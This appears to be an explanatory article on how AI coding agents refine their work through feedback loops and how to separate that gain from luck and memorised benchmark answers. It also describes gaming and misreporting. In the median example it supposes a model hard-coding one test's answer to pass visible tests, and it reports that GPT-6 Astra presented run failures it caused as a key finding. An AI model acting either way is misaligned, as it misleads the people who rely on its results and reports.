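# Iterative refinement by AI agents, and how to separate it from recall in benchmark results

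## What are one-shot, repeated and refined attempts, and what counts as recall?

In iterative refinement, an AI system attempts a task, something checks the attempt, and the system revises its work based on the result. Programmers routinely work this way when they write code, run it, read the error message and change the code. AI systems that can run their own code do the same, and they succeed more often than systems that must answer once and stop. Part of that advantage may have little to do with revision, because ten tries give ten chances to succeed by luck, and the system may also have seen the task or its solution in its training data.

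### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by hand. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers usually collect and clean huge amounts of data from across the internet, then spend weeks or months adjusting the strengths of the model's internal connections so that it picks up the patterns in the data. Afterwards they train it further on narrower material, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered the training data. If someone reported and fixed a software bug before that date, the data may contain both the bug and the fix.

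At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model can therefore answer the same question wrongly the first time and correctly the second.

An agent is a model together with software that lets it act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents by their independence, as AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines them by their structure, which suits the study of refinement better. Under this definition, an agent makes one or more model calls, interacts with the outside world, keeps track of the state of the work, receives results from its tools, and continues or stops accordingly. A single question with a single answer is the limiting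 case, with one model call and no outside action.

The harness is the software around the model. It determines what text the model receives, which tools it can call, when checks run and when the work ends. Some researchers use "scaffold" for the parts that exist before the model starts, such as instructions and tool definitions, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that harnesses keep rebuilding those parts during a run. Because the two are hard to separate, "harness" can stand for both. An agent's score always measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses, and the same model can be a one-shot system in one harness and a refining system in another.

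A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method of grading them. Many studies of programming agents use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task starts from a real problem report that the project's programmers have since resolved. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a code change. Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, then check that the bug is gone and that nothing else has broken. Visible tests are those whose results the agent may see while it works. The gold patch is the programmers' own fix, which serves as the reference solution. Gold patches and the projects they belong to are public, so they can end up in training data.

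### One attempt, several attempts, revised attempts

A one-shot attempt is a single attempt with no chance to revise. The model may write pages of reasoning before it answers, but the attempt is still one-shot if the first answer is final. Elsewhere, "one-shot" often means that the prompt contains one worked example.

In blind resampling, the harness gives the model the original prompt again without showing it the failed attempt, so each try is independent of the others. In refinement, the next prompt contains the previous attempt and feedback on it. For programs, this is mostly execution feedback, such as output, error messages and failed tests.

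Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed early on how much independent attempts alone can raise a model's score. They tested Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that they wrote by hand. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each. When it generated 100 samples per problem, each independent of the others, at least one passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems.

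The measure behind such figures is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. The obvious way to estimate it is to generate k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result swings widely from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead generated a larger number n of attempts per task (they used 200), counted the c correct ones, and asked how often a random choice of k out of the n would include a success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain only failures. For each task, then,

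pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent makes 10 attempts and 3 are correct, and the question is how it would do with 2. The 10 attempts form 45 pairs. The 7 failures form 21 pairs. The estimate is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53.

Computing pass@2 directly from the observed success rate of 0.3, as 1 − (1 − 0.3)² = 0.51, gives too low a value on average. This treats attempts as drawn with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice. The error can be large with few successes and a large k. With 1 success in 10 attempts and k = 10, this formula gives 0.65, while the estimator correctly gives 1 because the ten attempts include a success. How fast pass@k rises with k depends on how widely the tasks differ in difficulty.

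The measure also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues measured how much this matters with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% when they used the benchmark's own tests to choose from 100 samples. When they instead chose the sample whose tokens had the highest average probability, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from repetition therefore came from using the tests to choose. A comparison between resampling and refinement is fair only if both have the same means of telling success from failure.

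A fair comparison must also give the refinement loop and its baseline the same number of tries, but many published comparisons set a loop against a single attempt. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, argues that a loop deserves credit only for what it achieves beyond an equal number of uninformed tries. Verma compared several kinds of retry, with up to eight per task: blind resampling, retries that showed the model its failed program and said only that it was wrong (placebo feedback), and retries that showed the failed program with the real test output. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, real feedback scored 12.2 percentage points above the single attempt but 6.1 points below blind resampling, so whether feedback appeared to help depended on the baseline. Small models are poor at using feedback, so the size of the deficit may differ in stronger models.

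### Recall as a scale

Recall is success that depends on having seen the task, its answer or surrounding material in training. Contamination means that the training data contains benchmark tasks or answers, either verbatim or reworded. Contamination makes recall possible, but a model may still work out the answer to a contaminated task. Recall ranges from copying an answer to using a skill learned in training.

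Verbatim answers are at the top of the scale. OpenAI tested three models that were current in early 2026 and found striking cases in each. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that the gold patch had removed from one project's code. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identifier, reproduced the changed line and its line number. Models also copy when answering questions about code. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) reports near-verbatim copies of accepted answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

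Even verbatim recall depends on chance. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a training passage that a model fails to reproduce when the software always takes the most probable token. With random sampling, the same model reproduces the passage exactly with a probability of 16.2% per try, or about once in six tries on average. If the chance per try is p, the chance of at least one exact copy in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to repeated attempts at a problem, so extra draws give a model more chances to recall an answer as well as more chances to find one.

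A weaker form of recall is the remembered fix, where the model has the substance of the solution but not its wording. In one SWE-bench Verified task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, wrote that it was introduced around Django version 4.1 or 4.2, and continued with the task.

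In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide this part of the scale more finely. They gave models a task's identifier and a few fragments of the problem report, but no code, and revealed more fragments each round. Human experts judged whether each reply contained specifics that the prompt had not supplied, and sorted the evidence into no recall, recall of the affected files or names, recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of the actual patch or tests. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure may overstate recall, because a model that has read a lot of Django code could often infer from a bug report which file is at fault without having seen that bug.

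That sort of inference is familiarity, the next step down. Familiarity means knowing a project's names, layout and conventions, or the form of a benchmark's questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced familiarity with a task format. They further trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on altered versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, although the model had not been trained on any version of those problems. Accuracy on a separate benchmark of detective stories did not change. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new items in the same benchmark but not to other benchmarks. Their evidence for this limit is weak, as they acknowledge, because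 Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories, where guessing gives about 24%. When they repeated the exercise with MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, scores on a different benchmark, HumanEval, also rose, from 55% to 67%.

General skill learned from many examples is at the bottom of the scale. Researchers normally call this generalisation, because the model applies a procedure to numbers it has not met in that combination. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. Among the 500 most influential documents for each factual question, they found the answer for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics problems, they almost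 never found the answer in the most influential documents, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. Those documents tended to demonstrate a method, and a document that helped with one problem about the slope of a line usually helped with the others. The mathematics was school-level and the documents were only a sample of the training data, so the study does not show how far the same holds for hard programming tasks.

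Researchers disagree about where recall ends and generalisation begins. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), a study of code models, treats the two as ends of a spectrum with a blurry middle. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work in which models piece memories together from partly overlapping passages, so a text may be memorised even if it has no single original. *Reason to Rote* (2025) recounts some theorists' stronger claim that a model must memorise to generalise to rare cases at all. The distinction is hard to draw even for ordinary code. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Spiesberger and colleagues found a differently worded function for the same job in Olmo 3's training data. By their definition it is a duplicate of a test question, although any programming course would teach it.

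Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose judging prior exposure by the claim that the score is meant to support. Exposure counts as contamination when it lets a system reach the score by some route other than the claimed ability. Familiarity with Django is a legitimate part of the ability to fix Django bugs, but it undermines a claim about bugs in unfamiliar code. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the more radical objection that performance outside the range of the training data may matter little in practice if developers can bring all common tasks within that range. They partly accept this, but reply that anyone who takes this view should say so openly, and that even perfect interpolation between known examples may not equal the ability to handle new ones.

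### Where a loop's extra successes can come from

When an agent in a refinement loop solves tasks that the same model fails in one shot, the gain has several possible sources. One is having more attempts, an effect that blind resampling with the same number of attempts can measure. Another is information in the feedback. A failed test may reveal an input, the expected result and the actual result, none of which were in the original prompt, and the agent can use them to find the fault.

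Recall can also occur during refinement, if repeated cues bring up memorized material. Every round adds file names, function names and error messages to the prompt, and any of these might trigger recall of training data. Chen, Yang and colleagues relied on accumulating cues when they revealed problem reports piece by piece. OpenAI did so more aggressively, by having one model question another for 15 turns and adapt its approach after each reply. Both methods were meant to draw out memorized material, and OpenAI's questioning model had access to the gold patch. The results show that repeated cues can bring up a stored solution, but not how often ordinary test output does so.

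The remaining source is the environment, which can leak the answer during the run, for example through a version history that still contains the later fix or a web search that turns up the benchmark. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination and distinguish it from contamination during training, because it can affect even tasks that are private or newer than the training cutoff.

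## How does a refinement loop work, and how much does it add?

In a refinement loop, the model generates an attempt, the harness runs it and records the result, and the model diagnoses the fault and revises the attempt. These steps repeat until a stopping rule ends the work. Loops differ mainly in what the harness reports back to the model and in who or what decides that the work is finished.

### The steps in one example

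Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value once the list is in order, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The model generates this:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The harness executes the function on two visible tests. For `[5, 1, 3]` it returns 3, which is correct. For `[1, 2, 3, 4]` it also returns 3, but the right answer is 2.5. The harness records this and builds a new prompt from the task, the failed program and a message:

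```
FAILED: median([1, 2, 3, 4])
expected 2.5, got 3
```

The model now has to work out the cause, which the message does not give. Python counts positions from zero, so in a list of four the function picks position 2, the third number. In a list of odd length the same rule picks the true middle. The fault therefore affects only even lengths, and the model revises the function to treat them separately:

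```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The harness reruns both tests, both pass, and the loop stops. It has to rerun the first test too, because a revision can break code that used to work. If the model had averaged two neighbouring values for every list, `[1, 2, 3, 4]` would give 2.5, but `[5, 1, 3]` would give 2 instead of 3. Rerunning both tests would not catch a model that added a line returning 2.5 for exactly the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, but hidden tests with other inputs would.

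*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) defines each refinement step as cᵢ = M(p, cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁). The model M receives the problem p, its previous program cᵢ₋₁ and the error eᵢ₋₁ from that program, and returns a new program cᵢ.

The first median function is nearly right, and failures like this are the usual argument for repairing a program instead of starting again. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (Grishina, Liventsev et al., 2025) describes a "near-miss syndrome", in which models often write code that closely resembles a correct solution but fails its tests because of minor errors.

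Diagnosis seems to be the weak step in many loops. When Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) replaced GPT-4's explanations of its failed programs with a human programmer's, the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6% (*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*). Arimbur found that Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 percentage points over two repair rounds when prompted to work out the root cause first, and 6.7 points when asked only for a corrected function. Some of that difference may be noise, since the model's first-attempt scores varied by three points between sessions.

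Much newer models still misdiagnose failures on less tidy work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

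### What the harness reports back

A bare verdict such as "incorrect" is the least informative feedback, because it shows that something in the median function must change but not what. An error trace gives the type of error and the line where the program crashed. This helps with a misspelled variable but not with the median function, which runs without crashing. A failed input with the expected and actual results narrows the search much further. A written critique can even name the cause or propose a fix.

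*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these on 1,140 Python problems, with up to ten rounds of revision. A model scores 1 for a problem it solves on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third, and so on. GPT-4o scored 50.8 out of 100 without feedback. Compiler messages alone left the score unchanged, probably because Python reports few errors before a program runs. Results from some tests raised it to 55.0, and results from all of them raised it to 57.9.

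Han and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o write the critiques. A critic playing a novice, which mostly restated the error messages, added less than one point to any of these scores. A critic playing an expert, which had seen the reference solution, raised the score to 63.3 even without test results. Han and colleagues checked that the expert did not pass on the solution's code, but its advice still drew on the answer, so the result is closer to an upper limit for written feedback than to what a critic without the solution would achieve.

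Feedback can also contain instructions that the first prompt lacked. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) returned the failed input, the expected output and the actual output after a wrong answer. After a program ran too slowly, they told the model to optimise the algorithm's time complexity, meaning how quickly the running time grows with the input. They also put this instruction in the first prompt for 200 problems where speed mattered. Without any feedback, the added instruction substantially reduced the number of failed Java programs for all four models. If a loop gives the same instruction only in round two, its measured gain would include improvement that a better first prompt could have produced.

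Harnesses also differ in what they carry from round to round. Arimbur's passes on only the latest program and its error, while Zhang and Kothari's keeps every earlier program and message. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without the full history. The history did not raise the share of failed programs that the models fixed, and on competition-level problems it lowered that share by 7.5 percentage points. The models also repeated themselves more often with the history. Among the programs they never fixed, about 49% stayed the same for ten attempts, compared with about 38% without it. The models may treat earlier failures in the prompt as examples to copy.

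### Self-correction without an outside check

Later refinement loops follow the pattern of three methods from 2023. In Self-Refine, one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, without tests or other outside feedback. Self-Refine reported average gains of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, from dialogue to mathematical reasoning, judged partly by human preference. Self-Debugging runs the program against unit tests (small checks of single functions) and can ask the model to explain the faulty code before rewriting it. In Reflexion, an agent writes down what it learned from a failed attempt and uses those notes in the next one.

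Reflexion shows how easily a loop that seems self-contained can depend on an outside check. Its feedback came from tests that the model wrote itself, but Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* that Reflexion first ran the program on the hidden tests to decide whether to repair it. The model therefore never had the chance to break a correct program. Without that protection, self-written tests can repeat the model's own mistake. For example, a model that takes the median of `[1, 2, 3, 4]` to be 3 may well write a test that expects 3.

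Also in 2023, Huang and colleagues warned that language models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without external feedback. For code, *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares Self-Debug, which uses execution feedback, with Self-Refine, which does not, across 21 combinations of seven models and three Python benchmarks. Both methods revised the same first program once, so luck in the first attempt cannot explain the difference between them. Self-Debug raised the score in 16 combinations, by up to 9.57 percentage points, and changed nothing in the other five. Self-Refine, which used more tokens, lowered the score in 16, by up to 8.07 points, and raised it in four.

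The losses come from revising programs that were already right. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* describes this problem with Self-Refine on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The critic model reported nonexistent flaws in correct code, and the programmer model introduced real bugs while trying to fix them. Using a smaller, cheaper critic increased the losses and raised the total cost, because it kept the loop running longer.

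Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured how often revision fixes a program and how often it breaks one. They took correct and incorrect human-written C++ programs for 20 contest problems and asked two small models to find and fix bugs over repeated rounds, without test results or any record of earlier rounds. The repair rate α is the chance that a round turns an incorrect program into a correct one, and the damage rate β is the chance of the reverse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrote whole files, always choosing the most probable token, α was 10.1% for programs that began incorrect and β was 16.5% for programs that began correct. When it could replace only one fragment per round, α fell to 2.3% and β rose to 29.3%.

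These rates can be used to estimate when another round is worth running. If a share q of the programs is correct, one round repairs (1 − q)α and breaks qβ, so it helps only while q is below α/(α + β). That threshold is 38% with the whole-file rates and 7% with the fragment rates. The estimate is rough because the rates differ between programs and rounds. With random sampling, both whole-file rates dropped below 2%, though the rate of damage was still higher than the rate of repair. But the formula explains why unchecked revision can help a model that starts mostly wrong and hurt one that starts mostly right.

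In some runs, the model endlessly made and undid the same change, in some cases switching between a correct and an incorrect program. Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in the internal activity of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, that accompanied its judgement that code was buggy. Suppressing the pattern stopped the edits, which preserved every correct program but repaired none of the incorrect ones.

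Reliable tests remove most of this problem, because the loop stops revising a program once it passes, before the model can damage it. The number of solved tasks then cannot fall. When the same tests are also used for grading, the finding that the loop never lowers the score follows from its design.

### Gains on short programming tasks

Arimbur's loop works this way. Seven models attempted HumanEval and 257 problems from a cleaned-up version of MBPP, with up to four repairs after the first attempt. The figures are cumulative percentages of problems solved.

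| Model | HumanEval, first attempt | After 1 repair | After 4 repairs | MBPP, first attempt | After 1 repair | After 4 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 66.9 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 85.6 | 92.6 |
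| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 81.7 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 86.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 85.2 | 92.2 |

The total gains range from 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and from 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The gains depend heavily on the kind of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name and about 66% of those caused by invalid syntax, but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong result, as in the median example. Wrong results were also the most common failure for every model.

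These comparisons with one-shot attempts do not show what caused the gain, because each model had up to five tries in the loop and one in the baseline. Some of the gain also came from fixing faults that had little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval partly because its first score was low, and that score was low partly because the harness extracted some of its written reasoning along with the code. The effect of a low first score is clearer with Qwen3 32B, which rose from 75.0% to 89.0% with its reasoning mode on and from 87.8% to 92.7% with it off. The loop added nearly three times as much with reasoning on, but the final score was still lower. In a small trial on 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 16%, but Arimbur attributes the zero partly to that benchmark's rules for reading input and printing output.

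On MBPP, the feedback may also have supplied missing parts of the task. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena et al., 2021), which introduced MBPP, describes a problem that asks for a function "to count the most common words in a dictionary". Only the tests make clear that the function should return the four most common words, in descending order. Arimbur's models did not see the tests before their first attempt, so they could not have worked out such a detail. However, the cleaned-up version of MBPP should contain fewer of these gaps, and Arimbur attributes the larger gains to lower starting scores and shorter problems.

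The gains shrink quickly with each round. Across the seven models, the first repair round solved 78 more HumanEval problems, the second 21, the third 16 and the fourth 4, which left 110 of the 229 initial failures unsolved. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) describes the typical decline as exponential, meaning that each round's gain is a roughly constant fraction of the previous round's. This can happen even if models don't get worse at debugging, because they solve the easiest problems first, which leaves harder ones for later rounds.

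*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* reports the same early concentration of gains in newer models. The first revision produced 53% of the total improvement over ten attempts, measured by the share of tests that a program passes. The share of tests that a failed program passed at the start had a correlation of only 0.31 with whether it recovered, which counts against the near-miss argument that loops work mainly by fixing programs that were almost right. The results of the model's other first attempts at the same task predicted recovery better, with a correlation of 0.71. Each model made five first attempts per task, and a failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if at least one of the others had passed. Loops in this study therefore mostly helped with tasks that the model could already solve some of the time, and that a fresh attempt might also have solved.

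Models that reason at length before answering may keep improving for longer. Zhang and Kothari collected the 32 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, that four models had failed most often. They gave each model up to ten attempts per problem, with feedback from LeetCode's official tests. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving over the rounds and clearly outperformed the two that answer more directly, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. In a preliminary run with DeepSeek-R1 on ten of the problems, success levelled off after the eighth attempt. But choosing problems because models had failed them inflates the apparent gain, because some of those failures were bad luck and a second attempt would have succeeded even without feedback.

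### Runs of several hours

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks where improvement can continue almost indefinitely, whereas pass-or-fail tasks end at the first success and so cannot show how long improvement might continue. Its 40 problems come from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, in which the best solution is out of reach and competitors look for good ones. In one problem, the program must choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan the shortest route it can find. An agent can test its program on public inputs as often as it likes, see the scores and revise. A separate private evaluation then ranks the final program against the original human competitors and converts the rank into a performance score, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 3,500. The human average is 1,260.

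Four hours of refinement raised o4-mini from 841 to 1,520, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 832 to 1,352 and GPT-4.1 mini from 769 to 1,217. None of these models reached 2,000 on any problem in the shorter setting, but with four hours o4-mini did so on 15% of problems. In the one run that Imajuku and colleagues plot over time, the score was still rising significantly midway, so improvement continued past the second round, whereas on HumanEval it had largely stopped by then.

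The comparison understates the effect of feedback because the baseline already included some refinement. Imajuku and colleagues call the shorter setting one-shot, but it allowed up to five programs if the earlier ones failed to compile or produced badly formatted output. The comparison also overstates the effect because models made many more attempts in the long setting. There, o4-mini wrote more than 100 programs per problem, and its cost per problem rose from about 4 cents to about 7 dollars. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that the volume of programs helps to explain why models did better in contests that had lasted about four hours for humans than in those that had lasted one or two weeks.

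A more elaborate harness raised the scores further. On a subset of ten problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,167 with a basic version of the researchers' own agent and 1,264 when the prompt also described standard optimisation techniques. It scored 1,879 when the harness also developed many candidate programs in parallel. This version wrote about 1,000 programs and cost about 100 dollars per problem.

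Recall probably explains little of these results. Scores did not differ noticeably between contests held before and after each model's training cutoff. One of the researchers, a contest organiser, also read all 12 programs that scored 2,000 or more in the four-hour runs and found none that closely resembled a human competitor's submission.

An agent can also fail to use the time and tools it has to refine its work. Imajuku and colleagues tried the same three models in OpenHands, a general-purpose harness, with the same four-hour limit. On the ten-problem subset, o4-mini scored 859 in OpenHands, compared with 1,411 in the simple refinement loop. The low costs of the OpenHands runs suggest that the agents often quit early.

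The models of late 2026 still have this habit. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and on the research tasks the models tended to rely on their first attempts. More persistence might not have been enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best results reached 15% of the published technique's improvement.

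## How much would the same number of fresh attempts have added?

Giving a model the same number of fresh attempts, without feedback, shows how much of a refinement loop's gain comes from repetition alone. For small code models, fresh attempts usually do at least as well as revisions based on feedback. Stronger models can gain a great deal from feedback, especially when it draws on the tests or criteria used for grading.

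### The arithmetic of independent attempts

The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts at a task is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance per attempt. The tasks in a benchmark have different values of p, and putting their average into the formula overestimates the share solved. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the tasks and 0.01 for the other half. Ten attempts would solve nearly all the easy tasks but only 9.6% of the hard ones, or about 55% overall. Putting the average p of 0.255 into the formula gives 95% for ten attempts, which is more than even a hundred attempts would solve (about 82%).

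When tasks differ in difficulty, using the average always overstates what fresh attempts would achieve, because raising p adds little on tasks that are already easy. With ten attempts, raising p from 0.01 to 0.10 lifts the chance of success from 10% to 65%, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.59 changes almost nothing. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline task by task. A loop that solved 70% of the tasks in this example within ten tries would beat fresh attempts by 15 percentage points, but would appear to lose by 25 points if the baseline were calculated from the average.

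Mixed difficulty also produces diminishing returns without any feedback. In the same example, the first attempt solves 25.5% of tasks, the second solves 17% of those still unsolved, and the sixth solves 2.6% of those still unsolved. The steep decline that Arimbur found over successive repair rounds could therefore also appear if the model started over each time.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of tasks solved at least once keeps growing with the number of samples over a wide range. Olausson and colleagues compared repeated sampling with self-repair and found that fresh samples were often just as good once they counted the compute used for repairs. Later studies added placebos to test which part of a feedback message helps or harms.

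### Blind resampling and feedback in small models

Verma's comparison of retries tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open code model, on the 378 problems of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. Besides blind resampling, placebo feedback and real feedback, it included reflection, in which the model received real feedback and was asked to diagnose the fault in words before rewriting its code. The figures are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt and after up to eight retries.

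| Model size (parameters) | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Real feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

At the two smaller sizes, the models did worse when they saw their failed program than when they started afresh. The test output added between 0 and 2.6 points to the placebo score, too little to distinguish from chance. The failing inputs came from the same tests Verma used for grading, which should have favoured real feedback. At 7 billion parameters, the differences from blind resampling were also within the range of chance. Blind resampling used the fewest tokens at every size, while reflection used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens.

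Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, a model's tendency to stay close to a failed program in its prompt. Verma rated how similar each program's text was to that of the previous one, from 0 to 1. Showing the failed program raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38 over blind resampling. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Longer prompts alone do not seem to explain the harm, because adding two solved examples from other tasks had no detectable effect on the score. Reflection weakened the anchoring somewhat, which may be why, at the two larger sizes, it was the best of the three methods that showed the failed program.

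The penalty for seeing the failed program also depended on how good the model was. Verma repeated the experiment with a more precise version of the smallest model and with two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, another company's model. Across the six configurations, the gap between the placebo and blind resampling shrank as the first-attempt score rose, with a correlation of 0.96. The gap was 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the problems on the first attempt and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Verma's explanation is that anchoring is about equally strong in all six, but a better model's failed program is a better starting point.

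Part of this relationship arises because a stronger model fails fewer problems at first, which leaves fewer on which a bad retry can hurt. As a share of the initially failed problems, the penalty is about 17% for the weakest model, between 11% and 18% for the next four, and 7% for the strongest. The penalty still seems to shrink as models approach 7 billion parameters, but it is less closely tied to baseline skill than the correlation suggests.

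### Whether the content of feedback matters

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found a clearer role for content. The study used models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 task-model pairs where all eight earlier attempts had failed the visible tests. Each condition allowed four more attempts, and a success had to pass hidden tests as well.

| What the prompt added to the task | Pairs solved, out of 290 |
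|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and details of failed tests | 26 |
| Details of failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic reminders (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

Showing the models only the failed program cut the number of successes by more than two thirds, which is consistent with anchoring. Adding real test failures made up for that loss, while adding generic reminders in the same layout mostly did not. The content of the feedback therefore mattered here, but only by undoing the harm from the failed program, since the models did just as well with neither the program nor the feedback, on prompts less than a third as long. The advantage of real over generic feedback also reversed in a separate sample of 60 pairs, so it may not be robust.

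İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, found no such advantage. On 40 hard pairs, prompts containing real error patterns led to 10 successes, and placebo prompts with the same layout led to 12. İşcan also trained small additions to the models' weights on error information. The models solved 8 pairs with these additions, 8 without them, and 10 with additions trained on error information assigned to the wrong tasks. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Attempts also had to pass only the visible tests to count as successes.

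Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, used a placebo on a different task, writing tests for programming problems. Models were scored on the share of real faulty programs their tests caught. The researchers checked the tests against several accepted solutions, since a faulty test can reject a program for the wrong reason. After each refinement round, feedback showed the model which faulty programs each test input had caught. The placebo kept the number of catches but shuffled which input had caught which program.

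On 114 problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 6.1 points lower with real feedback than with fresh attempts, while a newer 9-billion-parameter one scored 2.7 points higher. The placebo had almost the same effects, a loss of 6.2 points and a gain of 3.2. On another 138 problems, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points with the first model and 0.3 with the second, but Liang and colleagues judged both results inconclusive. Their placebo still included the number of faulty programs the model had caught, so the comparison measures only the value of the finer detail in real feedback.

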